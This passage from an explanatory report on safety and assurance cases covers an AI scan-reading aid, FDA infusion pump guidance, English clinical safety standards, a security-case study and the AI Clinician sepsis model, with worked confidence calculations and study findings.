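| System: the aid and the clinicians together stay within the limit | Hazard analysis; clinicians caught 45 of 50 old cases that the AI had missed | The AI's miss rate (development), and early warning if it rises (resilience) |
| Development: the AI misses at most 1% of diseased cases on the two scanner models | A test on 299 diseased cases without a miss; records showing that the developers had not seen them | The intended use and the 1% limit (system) |
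| Resilience: the hospital notices if the aid fails or gets worse, and can work without it | Fault tests, a drill, a monitoring plan with a rule for switching the aid off | The list of tested scanner versions (development), and notice of updates (legal) |
| Legal: the manufacturer and the hospital meet their legal duties | Certificate, technical documentation, contract, training records | The facts behind those documents (all three) |

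The reasoning is that the aid starts within the limit, the hospital will notice and act if this changes, and each organisation is legally responsible for its part.

The argument still has the flaw found in the system layer, because the planned misses use up the whole allowance and leave no room for other errors. The development team could meet its 1% target without noticing this, so the person responsible for the top claim has to catch it.

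### What has to be reopened when a scanner changes?

Suppose the hospital buys a third scanner model, which will produce 100 of its 500 daily scans. The aid has not changed, but one of the manufacturer's conditions no longer holds for a fifth of the scans.

At first the aid correctly rejects these scans, so clinicians have to read 100 scans a day without it. If each takes three minutes instead of one, they need an extra 200 minutes a day. The claim about staffing is therefore the first to reopen, even though the hospital has not yet used the aid on the new machine.

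If the hospital wants to use the aid on the new scanner, it has to follow the links further:

| Claim | Reopen it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The AI misses at most 1% of diseased cases | Yes | The old test included no scans from this machine |
| Clinicians catch 90% of the AI's misses | Yes | The AI may make different mistakes on the new images |
| The aid refuses untested scans | Yes | The list of accepted scanners changes |
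| Monitoring would reveal a rise in the miss rate | Yes | Results from the other scanners could hide a problem with the new one |
| The manufacturer and the hospital meet their legal duties | Yes | The intended use and instructions change, and the manufacturer may need a new conformity assessment |
| Each result goes into the right patient's record | Quick check | The new machine may store names or dates differently |
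| One missed case per 100,000 scans is tolerable | No | This judgement does not depend on the scanner |
| Nobody tampered with the original training images | No | The images are the same |

A reopened claim may still be true. The AI may work just as well on the new scanner, but the scanner produces only about one scan a day that shows disease, so collecting the 299 cases needed to show this would take about ten months. The manufacturer could shorten this by using scans from other hospitals that have the same scanner model.

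SCSC recommends modular cases partly because smaller changes then require less of this work. Without a record of the links, the hospital would have to review the whole case or guess which parts the change affects.

Software can do some of the tracing. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes storing each safety claim as a computer-readable record of the property, the test result, the test conditions and a digital fingerprint of the tested model. If someone changes the model, the fingerprint no longer matches and the old result no longer counts. This would detect an unannounced update to the scan aid. A new scanner does not alter the model's fingerprint, so the software would detect that change only if the recorded conditions included the scanner models and the software checked them.

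### Safety arguments and confidence arguments

The table for the whole case shows that clinicians caught 45 of 50 old misses. A sceptical reader will ask how much that result proves. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose answering such questions in a confidence argument, separate from the safety argument. SCSC's division into risk and confidence arguments builds on this proposal.

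For example, part of the safety argument for an insulin pump is that it is unlikely to deliver too much insulin, whether it is giving the steady background dose, giving an extra dose for a meal, or being filled before use. This argument relies on a document that describes the pump's design.

The confidence argument gives reasons to trust the document. A reader may not know, for example, whether a word processor corrupted the file or a patient altered the pump. Hawkins and colleagues call such gaps in knowledge "assurance deficits". They reply that tests of the real pump would reveal errors in the document, and that the pump's own checks would probably detect tampering. For each important step, the writer has to give reasons to believe it, list the deficits, and explain why those that remain are acceptable.

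In the scan-reading case, the study of 50 old misses has a large deficit. Clinicians caught 90% of them, but if their true catch rate were only 80%, they would still do at least this well about 5% of the time. At 80%, twice as many patients would go undiagnosed as planned. Hawkins and colleagues describe four ways to deal with a deficit, and the hospital could try any of them:

- *Change the design.* The aid could hide its answer until the clinician has recorded an opinion.
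- *Restrict the use.* The hospital could exclude patients whose tumours are especially hard to see.
- *Strengthen the safety argument.* A stricter test of the AI could show that clinicians have fewer mistakes to catch.
- *Collect more evidence.* If clinicians caught 180 of 200 old misses, the hospital could be fairly sure that the true rate was at least 86%, although few hospitals would have 200 such scans.

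Hawkins and colleagues also recommend checking whether several lines of argument share a weakness. The AI's test and the clinicians' study both depend on records of who had the disease. A tumour too faint for anyone to have found appears in neither, so both results look better than they should. Someone who reviewed only one layer could easily miss this weakness.

Their only evidence that separation helps is early experience, in which they found the arguments clearer and the main safety argument shorter. Separation still seems sensible, because it lets a reader see at once which claims are about the product and which are about the quality of the evidence.

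### The arithmetic of doubt

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the four layer claims, and the top claim needs all four. If the claims are independent, confidence in all four is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81,

or about 81%. If they are not independent, the answer depends on how the doubts overlap. Imagine 100 equally likely possibilities, with each claim false in five of them. If the four claims fail in completely different possibilities, at least one claim is false in 20 of the 100, and confidence in all four is 80%. If they all fail in the same five, it is 95%. Without knowing how the doubts overlap, the assessor can guarantee only 80%.

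The 81% is the assessor's confidence in the argument that the aid stays within its limit. It does not mean that the assessor expects the aid to harm 19% of patients.

Confidence falls quickly as the number of necessary claims grows:

| Necessary claims, each held with 95% confidence | Confidence in all of them if independent | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 80% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% |
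| 20 | 36% | 0% |

To guarantee 95% confidence in all four layer claims together, the assessor would need 98.75% confidence in each. Even then, the top claim might not follow, because the hospital could have overlooked a hazard that none of the four claims covers.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to apply both calculations to whole assurance cases, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they no longer recommend either for general use. The results are always very low for a large case and depend little on the content of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby now choose the calculation according to how the claims support the conclusion.

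Sometimes two claims support the same conclusion in different ways. Suppose that testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods miss problems independently, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. But if the assessor is only 90% sure that the methods are different enough to justify this calculation, confidence drops to about 90%.

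In other cases, each claim covers a separate part of the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby then use a weighted average. In their example, one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, a second for 30%, and everything else for 10%. With 90%, 95% and 80% confidence in the three parts, overall confidence is

0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%.

The four layers fit neither pattern well, because a complete legal file is not a second way of showing that the AI finds tumours, and the legal layer is not responsible for a quarter of the missed cases. Every layer claim is necessary, so the low figures of 80% and 81% apply. Bloomfield and Rushby still consider such calculations appropriate for some arguments.

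### Can software calculate confidence in a whole case?

Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed methods for calculating confidence in a whole argument, most of them based on *Bayesian networks* or *Dempster–Shafer theory*. In a Bayesian network, each claim is a point in a diagram, and tables specify how probable a conclusion is when the claims beneath it are true or false. Dempster–Shafer methods keep ignorance separate from disbelief. An assessor might assign 60% to "the claim is true", 10% to "it is false" and 30% to "the evidence does not settle it". A single probability of 60% would not show how much of the remaining 40% reflects missing evidence and how much reflects evidence against the claim.

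Graydon, who had helped write the proposal for confidence arguments, and Holloway, a colleague at NASA, later reviewed twelve such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They slightly changed the examples that the methods' inventors had published and looked for implausible results, which they found for nine of the twelve. They could not test the other three because they had no example that they could reproduce or usefully change.

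One problem was that good evidence in many places could hide a lack of evidence in one. *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) gives the example of a system with 20 hazards, which counts as safe only if its makers have dealt with all of them. If the evidence about one hazard is missing, or shows that the hazard occurs too often, confidence that the system is safe should collapse. In six of the methods, confidence fell by only a few percentage points.

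Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence in favour of the methods. One had been tested on 31 master's students, but its inventors apparently used the same answers to set up the method and to check it. For another, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but their agreement does not show that it works. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. The inventors had not shown that their methods were better than unaided judgement, although an occasional implausible result does not prove that a method is worse.

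Nešić and colleagues designed a method that avoids this failure by counting only the possibility that every necessary claim is true. With good evidence for all 20 hazards, its minimum confidence in safety was 0.56. When the evidence for one hazard was bad, this fell to 0.057, a clear warning.

But 0.56 is an awkward result for a system with no known defect. The same system with only two hazards scored 0.81. A team that searches hard and lists 20 hazards could therefore get a lower score than a careless team that lists two. Nešić and colleagues suggest a different pass mark for more complex systems, but leave how to set it to future work.

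Bloomfield and Rushby say their new method is not vulnerable to Graydon and Holloway's examples. They use it only after people have checked the logic of the argument and looked for objections. They argue that numbers can help because words are vague. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials had different ideas of what a "fair chance" of success meant. Numbers can also mislead. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, engineers worried about seals in cold weather, but managers relied on risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

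For the scan aid, the most useful calculation is probably a comparison of how much the overall result improves when confidence in each estimate rises. If raising confidence in the clinicians' catch rate improves it most, the hospital knows to pay for a study of that rate next. The comparison can be useful even if nobody believes the overall percentage.

### Three ways to decide

*Every layer must pass.* The hospital sets a minimum for each layer and rejects the aid if any layer falls short. Zhao automates this kind of rule with software that blocks a release when a required claim has no valid evidence. The rule is simple, and nobody can argue away a failed test at the last minute. It works badly if a trivial fault, such as an outdated address in a document, can fail a layer. Passing all four layers also does not prove that the whole is safe, as the allowance for missed cases showed.

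Giving the whole the lowest score is not always cautious enough either. In one of Zhao's examples, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, and the pair receives 0.6. But if the pair is right only when both models are right, and they make their mistakes on different inputs, the pair could be right only 40% of the time.

*Average the scores.* Suppose an assessor scores two scan aids from 0 to 100 on each layer, and the pass mark is 75:

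| | System | Development | Resilience | Legal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Aid B | 100 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 80 |

Both aids pass, even though Aid B scored 20 on development because its model mostly ignores the scan, as some chest X-ray models do. Its alarms, instructions and certificates may be excellent, but they can't make up for a model that fails to detect tumours. Giving development more weight would expose this defect, but would also make it easier for a good development score to hide a fatal defect in another layer.

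Averages are suitable for combining risks of the same kind, but even then they can hide a higher risk for one group. If the AI misses 0.5% of diseased cases on the old scanners, which produce 80% of the scans, and 3% on the new scanner, which produces the rest, its average miss rate is 1%. The total number of missed cases is within the limit, but the risk of a missed case is six times as high for patients on the new scanner as for the others.

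*Trade off weaknesses by judgement.* Hawkins and colleagues accept that strong evidence in one part of a case can make up for a weakness elsewhere, provided that someone explains how. A reasonable test is whether the strength reduces the same harm or the same doubt. Suppose the hospital cannot show that clinicians catch more than 80% of the AI's misses. The manufacturer could test the AI on 748 diseased cases instead of 299. If it missed none, its miss rate would probably be below 0.4%, and the expected number of undiagnosed patients per 100,000 scans would be at most

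100,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 × 0.2 = 0.8.

This makes up for the weaker evidence about clinicians and leaves some of the allowance for wrongly dismissed warnings. The manufacturer's certificate could not do the same, because it does not reduce the number of missed tumours. The calculation relies on two estimates, each with 95% confidence, so the hospital can be at least 90% confident that both are correct.

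The danger is that people who want to buy the product will find a trade-off that lets them. The experts in the ExamAI discussions also worried that different auditors might reach different verdicts on the same case, and there are no agreed criteria to prevent this. A written record at least lets others challenge the decision. SCSC suggests recording the risk, why reducing it further is impractical, the expected benefits, the evidence against the decision, and what would trigger a review. The record should also name who bears the risk. SCSC gives the example of self-driving cars, whose passengers get most of the benefit while cyclists and pedestrians may bear more of the risk.

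Combining the first and third rules is probably the best approach for the scan aid. Some claims should have to meet a fixed minimum, however strong the rest of the case is. These include the claims that the AI uses the scan, that the hospital can work without the aid, and that the product is legal to use. Once those minimums are met, the person responsible for the top claim can weigh the remaining doubts. The hospital could also approve the aid in part, starting with the two tested scanner models and having clinicians read scans from the third without it until the new test is complete.

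## What happened when assurance cases were used for medical device software?

The FDA began recommending assurance cases to makers of infusion pumps in 2010, after years of reported pump failures. These pumps deliver drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a set rate. Like most of the software in this section, their software is ordinary code rather than a learned model. Even so, manufacturers, hospitals and regulators found it hard to write and review good cases.

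### Infusion pumps from 2005 to 2014

Infusion pumps were the subject of about 56,000 adverse event reports and 87 recalls from 2005 to 2009, according to *Assurance Cases for Model-based Development of Medical Devices* (Ayoub, Kim and colleagues, 2012). About 560 of the reports (1%) involved deaths, and about 19,000 (34%) involved serious injuries. Manufacturers must report any event in which their device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, so a report does not prove that the pump caused the harm.

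Common problems included software errors, confusing controls, broken parts, battery failures and alarms that did not sound. Some manufacturers could not find the cause of a failure and reported it as "unknown". According to the FDA, later analyses traced many of these failures to design problems that the manufacturers could have corrected during development.

In April 2010 the FDA published draft guidance that recommended an assurance case. *Assurance Cases for Medical Devices* (Weinstock, 2011) explains that the agency no longer wanted to rely mainly on a hazard analysis and test results. The FDA also wanted manufacturers to argue why their engineering was good enough.

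The first attempts went badly. In August 2010 the trade newsletter *The Gray Sheet* published "Early Infusion Pump 'Assurance' Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says" (CDRH is the FDA's centre for medical devices). In April 2011 Weinstock, whose institute had been discussing assurance cases with the FDA for about five years, said more specifically that the submissions had too few "stepping stones" between claims and evidence. For example, a manufacturer might put the claim "the pump does not overdose patients" directly above a thick test report and leave the reviewer to find the connection. Weinstock also acknowledged that the criteria for judging a case were still subjective, so manufacturers probably found it hard to know how much argument would be enough.

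### What does the final guidance recommend?

The FDA published the final version of its guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, in December 2014. It recommends that manufacturers use a safety case to show that a new or significantly changed pump is as safe and effective as one already on sale, even if the pump updates an older one that never had a safety case. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law. In 2023 the FDA added a cover page that updates the advice on software documentation but keeps the recommendation to use a safety case.

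A safety case that follows the guidance has these features:

- *A wide boundary.* The system includes the tubing, the network, the patient, the user and the place of use, as well as the pump.
- *Four main hazards.* These are errors in delivery, the wrong drug, contamination, and injuries such as burns or electric shocks. The FDA lists dozens of possible causes, from software errors to pets that damage the pump, and expects manufacturers to look for more.
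- *A separate confidence argument.* It gives reasons to believe that the hazard analysis is complete.
- *Reasons for each pass mark.* For example, the manufacturer explains why the pump's dosing accuracy is good enough for the drugs it will deliver.
- *A link from every hazard to a safeguard and its tests.*
- *An analysis of the safeguards themselves.* The manufacturer asks nearly the same four questions about each safeguard as STPA asks about control actions.

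The FDA based several of these recommendations on its experience of reviewing safety cases. It also advises manufacturers to write the case while they design the pump, when changes are cheaper, and to keep it up to date afterwards. Its reviewers compare the arguments with reports from pumps already in use. For example, a reviewer could challenge the part of a case that relies on an alarm that nurses often silence on similar pumps.

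### Following one hazard in the generic infusion pump case

Before the draft guidance appeared, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University had tried to show what an assurance case for a pump could look like. *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* (Weinstock and Goodenough, 2009) presents part of a case for an imaginary pump. Using an imaginary pump avoided problems with trade secrets.

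One of their examples is a battery that runs out. Pumps have batteries so that patients can walk around, and a safety requirement might be that alarms start between 10 and 15 minutes before the battery is empty. A manufacturer can test this easily, but the test does not show whether ten minutes is long enough. Weinstock and Goodenough therefore start from the top claim and work down to the requirement:

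1. The pump is safe for use on patients. The argument considers each hazard in turn, including giving too little of a drug.
2. The manufacturer has dealt adequately with battery exhaustion, one cause of giving too little.
3. The pump notifies a caregiver soon enough before the battery runs out, but not so early that the caregiver ignores the alarm.
4. Three claims support this one: the alarms start within the stated period, people can hear and recognise them, and the warning leaves enough time to act.
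5. The evidence for the first of these three claims is a set of test results. The manufacturer also has to argue that the pump estimates its remaining battery life accurately, and that the tests included old batteries and heavy electrical loads.

Suppose a night nurse needs twelve minutes to reach the pump. The pump could pass every battery test and still stop before the nurse arrives. The branch makes this problem visible because it separates a claim about the pump from claims about the ward. Of the four layers, the system layer covers whether the nurse can hear the alarm and arrive in time, and the development layer covers the accuracy of the battery estimate. The warning is a resilience measure.

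The branch is unfinished, however. The test results are placeholders because the pump doesn't exist, and the claims about hearing the alarm and having enough time have no evidence. The claim about hearing the alarm could need a large argument of its own, since several bedside machines may sound alarms at once.

Weinstock and Goodenough had hoped to write a complete case, but limited resources led them to concentrate on how caregivers program the pump. One hazard there is "bounce", the repeated-keystroke fault already seen in real pumps. As evidence, they propose the keypad's design document and error logs that show few or no such problems.

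Another part of the case uses a hospital's log as evidence that programming errors are rare. But staff can log only the errors they discover, so a short log could mean either that the pump is easy to program or that nobody notices the mistakes. A new pump also has no log to use as evidence.

Weinstock later proposed turning the keypad argument into a reusable pattern. A manufacturer with a suitable keypad would supply five pieces of evidence, which the FDA could review without reading the argument. This would save time, but it brings back some of the checklist approach that safety cases were supposed to improve on. A keypad that works well with bare fingers may not work with gloves, so the reviewer would still have to check that the pattern's assumptions hold for the new pump, as Weinstock and Goodenough had pointed out.

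### What did the open analgesia pump project add?

A patient-controlled analgesia pump lets patients give themselves extra painkiller by pressing a button. The software has to prevent an overdose however often they press it. In a project that the FDA initiated, a team at the University of Pennsylvania built working software for such a pump and wrote a safety case for it. The FDA supplied the safety requirements and a model of how the software should behave. Ayoub and colleagues describe the main steps:

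1. The team translated the FDA's model and requirements by hand into a form that UPPAAL, a verification program, could process.
2. UPPAAL checked whether the translated model met the requirements.
3. Another program turned the model into computer code.
4. The team wrote more code by hand to connect this code to the pump's clock and other hardware.
5. It ran test sequences on the finished software and compared the results with the model's behaviour.

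This produced stronger evidence than the placeholders in the generic case, because UPPAAL can check every state the model can reach, while testers can try only some of them. But the proof applies only to the model. If the team had translated a requirement wrongly in the first step, the proof could have succeeded for a pump that overdoses patients. The proof also does not cover the code the team wrote by hand.

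The team dealt with such doubts in a separate confidence argument, as Hawkins and colleagues had recommended. The safety argument relies on the proof and the code generator, and the confidence argument contains the reasons to trust these tools and the way the team used them. Ayoub and colleagues developed a method for finding gaps. For each tool or piece of evidence, the writer fills in a standard map of what would make it trustworthy, and any branch that does not end in evidence is a gap.

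The team planned to publish everything, including the safety case, and by 2012 some manufacturers were already using parts of the project in their FDA submissions. This suggests that worked examples were useful, although it is not evidence that the manufacturers' pumps became safer.

### Security cases at a large company

Both pump projects concentrated on accidents and mistakes rather than attacks. In *Evaluating the Role of Security Assurance Cases in Agile Medical Device Development*, Fransson, Andersson and colleagues (2024) tried out a method for arguing that software is secure against attacks at a pharmaceutical company with more than 50,000 employees. The company treats the product, an app that collects patients' data during clinical trials, as a medical device.

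The method, CASCADE, came from the car industry. It divides a security case into four blocks, illustrated here with invented claims about the app:

- *White hat:* what needs protection. Nobody may change a patient's answers without permission.
- *Black hat:* how an attacker could cause harm. Someone steals a doctor's password and changes the answers.
- *Resolver:* what the company does about the risk. The app requires a second login step, and tests show that it works.
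- *Generic:* what applies to all the company's products. Every developer has had security training.

CASCADE also includes quality claims, which give reasons to believe that the lists of assets and threats are complete and that the evidence is sound. They serve much the same purpose as a confidence argument.

The researchers first wrote two practice cases for a small web server. They then interviewed two software leads and the company's coordinator for medical device software, and worked with the company's engineers to write part of a case for the app. They also compared CASCADE with seven standards and guidelines, interviewed the coordinator again, and held two focus groups. In total, six employees took part.

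The coordinator listed 15 possible uses for a security case, and a focus group added two more, for a total of 17. They include the following:

| Purpose | Possible uses |
|---|---|
| Compliance | Show regulators that the company has considered the relevant security risks and has evidence for its claims |
| Assessment | Judge the product's quality, decide whether it is ready for release, add test results to strengthen the case |
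| Planning | Estimate the staff needed, choose the next security tasks, decide what to test |
| Monitoring | Follow suppliers' progress, check that the app meets all its security requirements |
| Reuse | Start a new project with claims and evidence from an old one |

Employees considered these uses worthwhile, but the study did not measure whether they saved work or made the app harder to attack. The participants had learned about security cases from the researchers, and some of the findings were confirmed only by the coordinator. The study therefore provides reasonable evidence that CASCADE can fit into a company's work, but little evidence about its benefits.

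The proposed changes to the company's process are probably the most useful result. The company develops software in short cycles, and a group of managers and designers approves each feature before work starts and again before release. The group had no security specialist, so the participants suggested adding a "security architect" with two tasks:

- *Before work starts*, the architect checks that anything new that needs protection appears in both the system's design document and the security case.
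- *Before release*, the architect checks that the developers have updated the case. This update becomes part of the company's definition of "done".

For example, if the developers wanted patients to upload photographs, under these rules they could not start until the security case listed the photographs as something to protect. This would keep the case up to date with the product. Fransson and colleagues point out that the company already kept detailed safety documents, so the change would be harder for a company without that habit.

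Security claims also have to connect to patient safety. An attacker who copies patients' names violates their privacy, but one who changes their medical data could injure them. The participants suggested marking security claims that affect patient safety with the colours and scores from the company's existing risk ratings. This would take little extra work, but somebody still has to justify the ratings.

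### Clinical safety cases in England

English law requires clinical safety cases for health software. The manufacturer writes one under the standard DCB0129, and each health organisation writes another about its own use of the product under DCB0160. Both must appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a clinician trained in software safety, and keep a log of hazards. An organisation may accept a high remaining risk if it cannot practicably reduce it further and the benefits to patients outweigh the risk.

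*What is the Safety Case for Health IT?* (Habli, White and colleagues, 2018) studied the quality of these cases. The researchers held three workshops with 34 clinicians, engineers and safety assessors. Safety experts at NHS Digital, the public body that ran the scheme, also reviewed case reports for 20 systems, including electronic prescribing and health records. Only one expert read each report, so the study does not show how well reviewers would agree.

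The cases had two strengths: a systematic approach to risk and strong involvement by clinicians. The weaknesses were more serious:

- Most reports lacked a detailed description of the software and the place of use.
- Some hazards were too technical ("network unavailability"), while others were too general ("wrong prescription"). A more useful entry might be that a doctor with two patients' records open prescribes for the wrong one.
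- Hospitals often copied the manufacturer's hazards without adapting them.
- Teams estimated risks from expert judgement and seldom explained the estimates.
- Training was one of the most common safeguards, although participants considered it a weak one.
- Teams often did the work late, as a "tick-box exercise", to confirm a decision that they had already made.

Participants blamed a lack of money and staff for some of these problems. The criticism is fairly credible because two of the authors and all the reviewers worked for the body that promoted the scheme, and they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

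Many systems have no safety case. In early 2025, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. The 204 that replied reported 14,747 deployments, counting a product used by ten hospitals as ten deployments. Among deployments with enough information, 17.3% had both safety cases, 13.3% had one, and 70.1% had neither. These figures total slightly more than 100% because some organisations did not answer every question.

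The replies give some reasons. One organisation did not ask suppliers for their safety cases, and another reviewed older systems only after a serious incident or during further development. Some counted only their main record systems as health software. Weak enforcement probably contributed too. Sujan and Habli (2021) note in *Safety cases for digital health innovations* that the authorities enforced the standards only for systems that connect directly to national infrastructure.

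A missing document does not prove that software is dangerous, and Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of the existing cases. But software faults can stay hidden for years. An error in one supplier's version of QRISK2, which estimates the risk of heart disease, lasted from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. A safety case might have led someone to check the calculations earlier, or it might have contained the same mistake.

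Oskrochi and colleagues want outside checks on compliance, a central database of manufacturers' cases, and more training for clinical safety officers, who typically receive only 9 to 12 hours. They also point out that the standards do not define a good safety case or provide a way to audit one. NHS England was reviewing both standards in 2025. Stricter enforcement alone could mostly produce more copied hazard lists, so the quality of the cases deserves at least as much attention as enforcement.

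### Passing a case from manufacturer to hospital

Copying the hazards identified by the manufacturer is especially risky when the hospital configures part of the product. "Smart" infusion pumps, for example, use a drug library, a list of doses and limits that the hospital prepares. English safety investigators examined the introduction of these pumps in 2020. According to Sujan and Habli, the hospitals did not clearly understand who would use the pumps or how the pumps would interact with other systems. Doctors could also confuse drug concentrations if these differed between libraries.

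The manufacturer can show that the pump applies the limits in the library correctly, but only the hospital can show that those limits are right for its patients and that someone updates them on every pump.

ISO's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (ISO/TS 81001-2-1, 2025) is meant to help with this division of work. The manufacturer uses an assurance case to explain the product's risks, and the hospital builds on it in a case for its own network, staff and procedures. An organisation that follows the specification must state at least one goal, justify the top goal, and connect its goals to evidence through an argument.

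The specification includes a six-step method for writing a case. For the hospital's part of the pump case, the steps could look like this:

1. *Identify the goal.* The pumps are acceptably safe on the children's ward.
2. *Define its basis.* Name the pump model, the ward and the version of the drug library.
3. *Identify the strategy.* Argue over the ways in which a child could receive the wrong dose.
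4. *Define the basis of the strategy.* Refer to the hazard log and explain why this approach is suitable.
5. *Elaborate the strategy.* One smaller goal is that every limit in the library is correct for a child's weight.
6. *Identify the solution*, which here means the evidence. Two pharmacists have checked every limit independently.

The writer repeats the steps until every branch ends in evidence. ISO advises citing a specific test result instead of a whole report, which would help with the missing "stepping stones" in the early pump cases. Annexes provide patterns for general risks, security and AI. The specification dates from January 2025, and no study of cases that follow it seems to exist yet.

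### Which of the four layers did these cases cover?

None of these cases or guidelines uses the four layers, but most of their content fits into them:

| | System | Development | Resilience | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA pump guidance | Users, patients and place of use | Tests of software and hardware | Alarms, faults and network security | Mostly outside the case, through inspections and incident reports |
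| Generic pump | Mainly programming by caregivers | Keypad design and tests | Battery warning, but most malfunctions left out | Left out |
| Analgesia pump | Relies on requirements from the FDA | Main subject | Limited | Left out |
| CASCADE | Ratings of harm to patients | Security requirements and staff skills | Main subject, limited to attacks | Comparison with standards |
| English safety cases | Main subject, often too general | Depends on the manufacturer's evidence | Monitoring required, but little feedback on whether safeguards work | The case is itself a legal duty, but does not cover others |
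| ISO specification | Handover to the hospital | Evidence from the manufacturer | Security and later changes | Pattern for complying with a risk management standard |

The pump cases cover the legal layer least. This need not be a weakness if someone else checks legal compliance, as the FDA does when it inspects factories. The development layer is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to reuse these cases for AI, because they concentrate on requirements, code and tests, and have no place for claims about training data.

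### Did infusion pumps become safer?

It is unclear whether the guidance reduced harm. Sujan and Habli reported in 2021 that nobody had evaluated its effect on adverse events. No study seems to isolate the effect of assurance cases on recalls, injuries or review times.

Counting recalls before and after 2014 would not show whether safety cases made pumps safer. In its 2014 guidance, the FDA also gave detailed advice on testing and said that it might inspect factories before clearing a pump for sale and refuse clearance if it found serious problems. A fall in recalls could be due to any of these measures. A rise could mean that hospitals were using more pumps or that manufacturers were finding faults sooner. Older pumps without a safety case would also have stayed in use for years.

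The effect on review times is just as uncertain. Weinstock and Goodenough expected safety cases to speed up reviews, especially of modified devices, because reviewers could focus on the changed parts of the argument. A poor case could slow the review if the reviewer had to send it back.

The FDA could learn how safety cases fail by comparing old ones with later pump recalls. For each recalled pump that had a safety case, FDA staff could check whether the manufacturer had listed the hazard that led to the recall. If many manufacturers had missed it, they would need better ways of finding hazards. If they had listed it but relied on weak evidence, reviewers would need to be stricter. The comparison would not show how many injuries safety cases prevent.

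To estimate that number, researchers would have to compare similar devices with and without safety cases. Sujan and Habli think this would be easier in healthcare than in industries where accidents are rare. Infusion pumps alone produced an average of about 11,000 reports a year from 2005 to 2009, so even a 10% fall would mean about 1,100 fewer reports a year. That change should be easy to detect, but researchers would still need a good comparison group to tell whether safety cases caused it.

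## How have assurance cases been used and tested for medical AI?

Most published assurance work on medical AI covers only part of a safety case. Researchers have written safety requirements for a research prototype, planned a safety case for an ambulance service, and asked developers whether AMLAS would suit them. Britain's medical device regulator has run a programme in which developers test individual safeguards. Nobody seems to have published a complete safety case for a medical AI product together with results for patients.

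### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about the right balance. Researchers at Imperial College London built the AI Clinician to recommend doses of both.

According to *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020), the system takes 48 items from a patient's electronic record every four hours and recommends a broad range for each dose. It learned from past patients' records through reinforcement learning, which counted survival to 90 days as a success and death as a failure, so the training did not mark any single decision as dangerous.

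Festor and colleagues used AMLAS to fill this gap. From expert opinion and earlier research, they defined four situations in which a patient probably gets far too much or too little of one of the treatments. They then counted how often clinicians had made these dosing decisions in 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. Each data point is a moment when someone had to choose the doses.

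| Patient's condition | Dangerous decision | Data points with this condition | How often clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Very low blood pressure | No vasopressors and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| B: High blood pressure | The maximum dose of vasopressors | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C: Very low blood pressure, and low pressure in the large veins near the heart | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
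| D: Normal blood pressure, high pressure in those veins, and more than 10 litres of excess fluid | The maximum dose of fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The AI Clinician made fewer dangerous recommendations than the clinicians in situations A, B and D. In situation C, which was rare, the difference was not statistically significant. Doctors have no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a range of cut-offs and got similar results.

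They then retrained the system with a 30-point penalty for every dangerous decision, a value they found by trial and error. Clinicians made 21,489 dangerous decisions (2.2% of data points). The original system recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929 (1.9%), 12% fewer than the clinicians.

This shows that developers can quantify a hazard and train a model to avoid it. It is weaker evidence that the retrained system is safer, because the evaluation counted the same decisions that the training had penalised, and did so in the training data. AMLAS would require a further test on data the developers had not seen.

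A penalty also discourages dangerous recommendations without ruling them out, and the retrained system still made thousands of them. All four situations depend on a few recorded measurements, so ordinary software could hold back any recommendation that fits one of these situations and refer the decision to a clinician.

### What past records cannot show

The comparison with clinicians is less favourable to the AI than it looks, because the study counts some decisions as dangerous even though doctors may have had good reasons for them, which the records seldom give. Festor and colleagues found that patients left untreated with low blood pressure tended to be less ill in other ways, so their doctors may have chosen to wait. The researchers tried to exclude patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, but some probably remained. Doctors may also raise blood pressure deliberately after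 certain kinds of bleeding around the brain.

Situation A accounts for 15,630 of the clinicians' 21,489 dangerous decisions (73%), so it matters most. It is also one of the situations in which doctors are most likely to have had a good reason for their decisions. If many of those decisions were sensible, the AI's lower total might partly reflect unnecessary treatment.

Records also include outcomes only for the doses that patients received, so nobody knows whether a patient would have lived if the AI had given a different dose. Statistical methods can estimate this, and both versions of the AI scored far above the clinicians. But the scores depend on how many points the researchers assigned to survival, death and dangerous decisions. The researchers therefore did not assess how the safe and unsafe decisions affected patients.

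Some facts are never recorded. Habli and colleagues give the example of fluid loss that cannot be measured electronically. The system might recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much already. They also point out that the system uses only the patient's current state, so it could recommend a sudden change in the dose of vasopressors. None of the four situations covers this, because each concerns the size of a dose and not how fast it changes.

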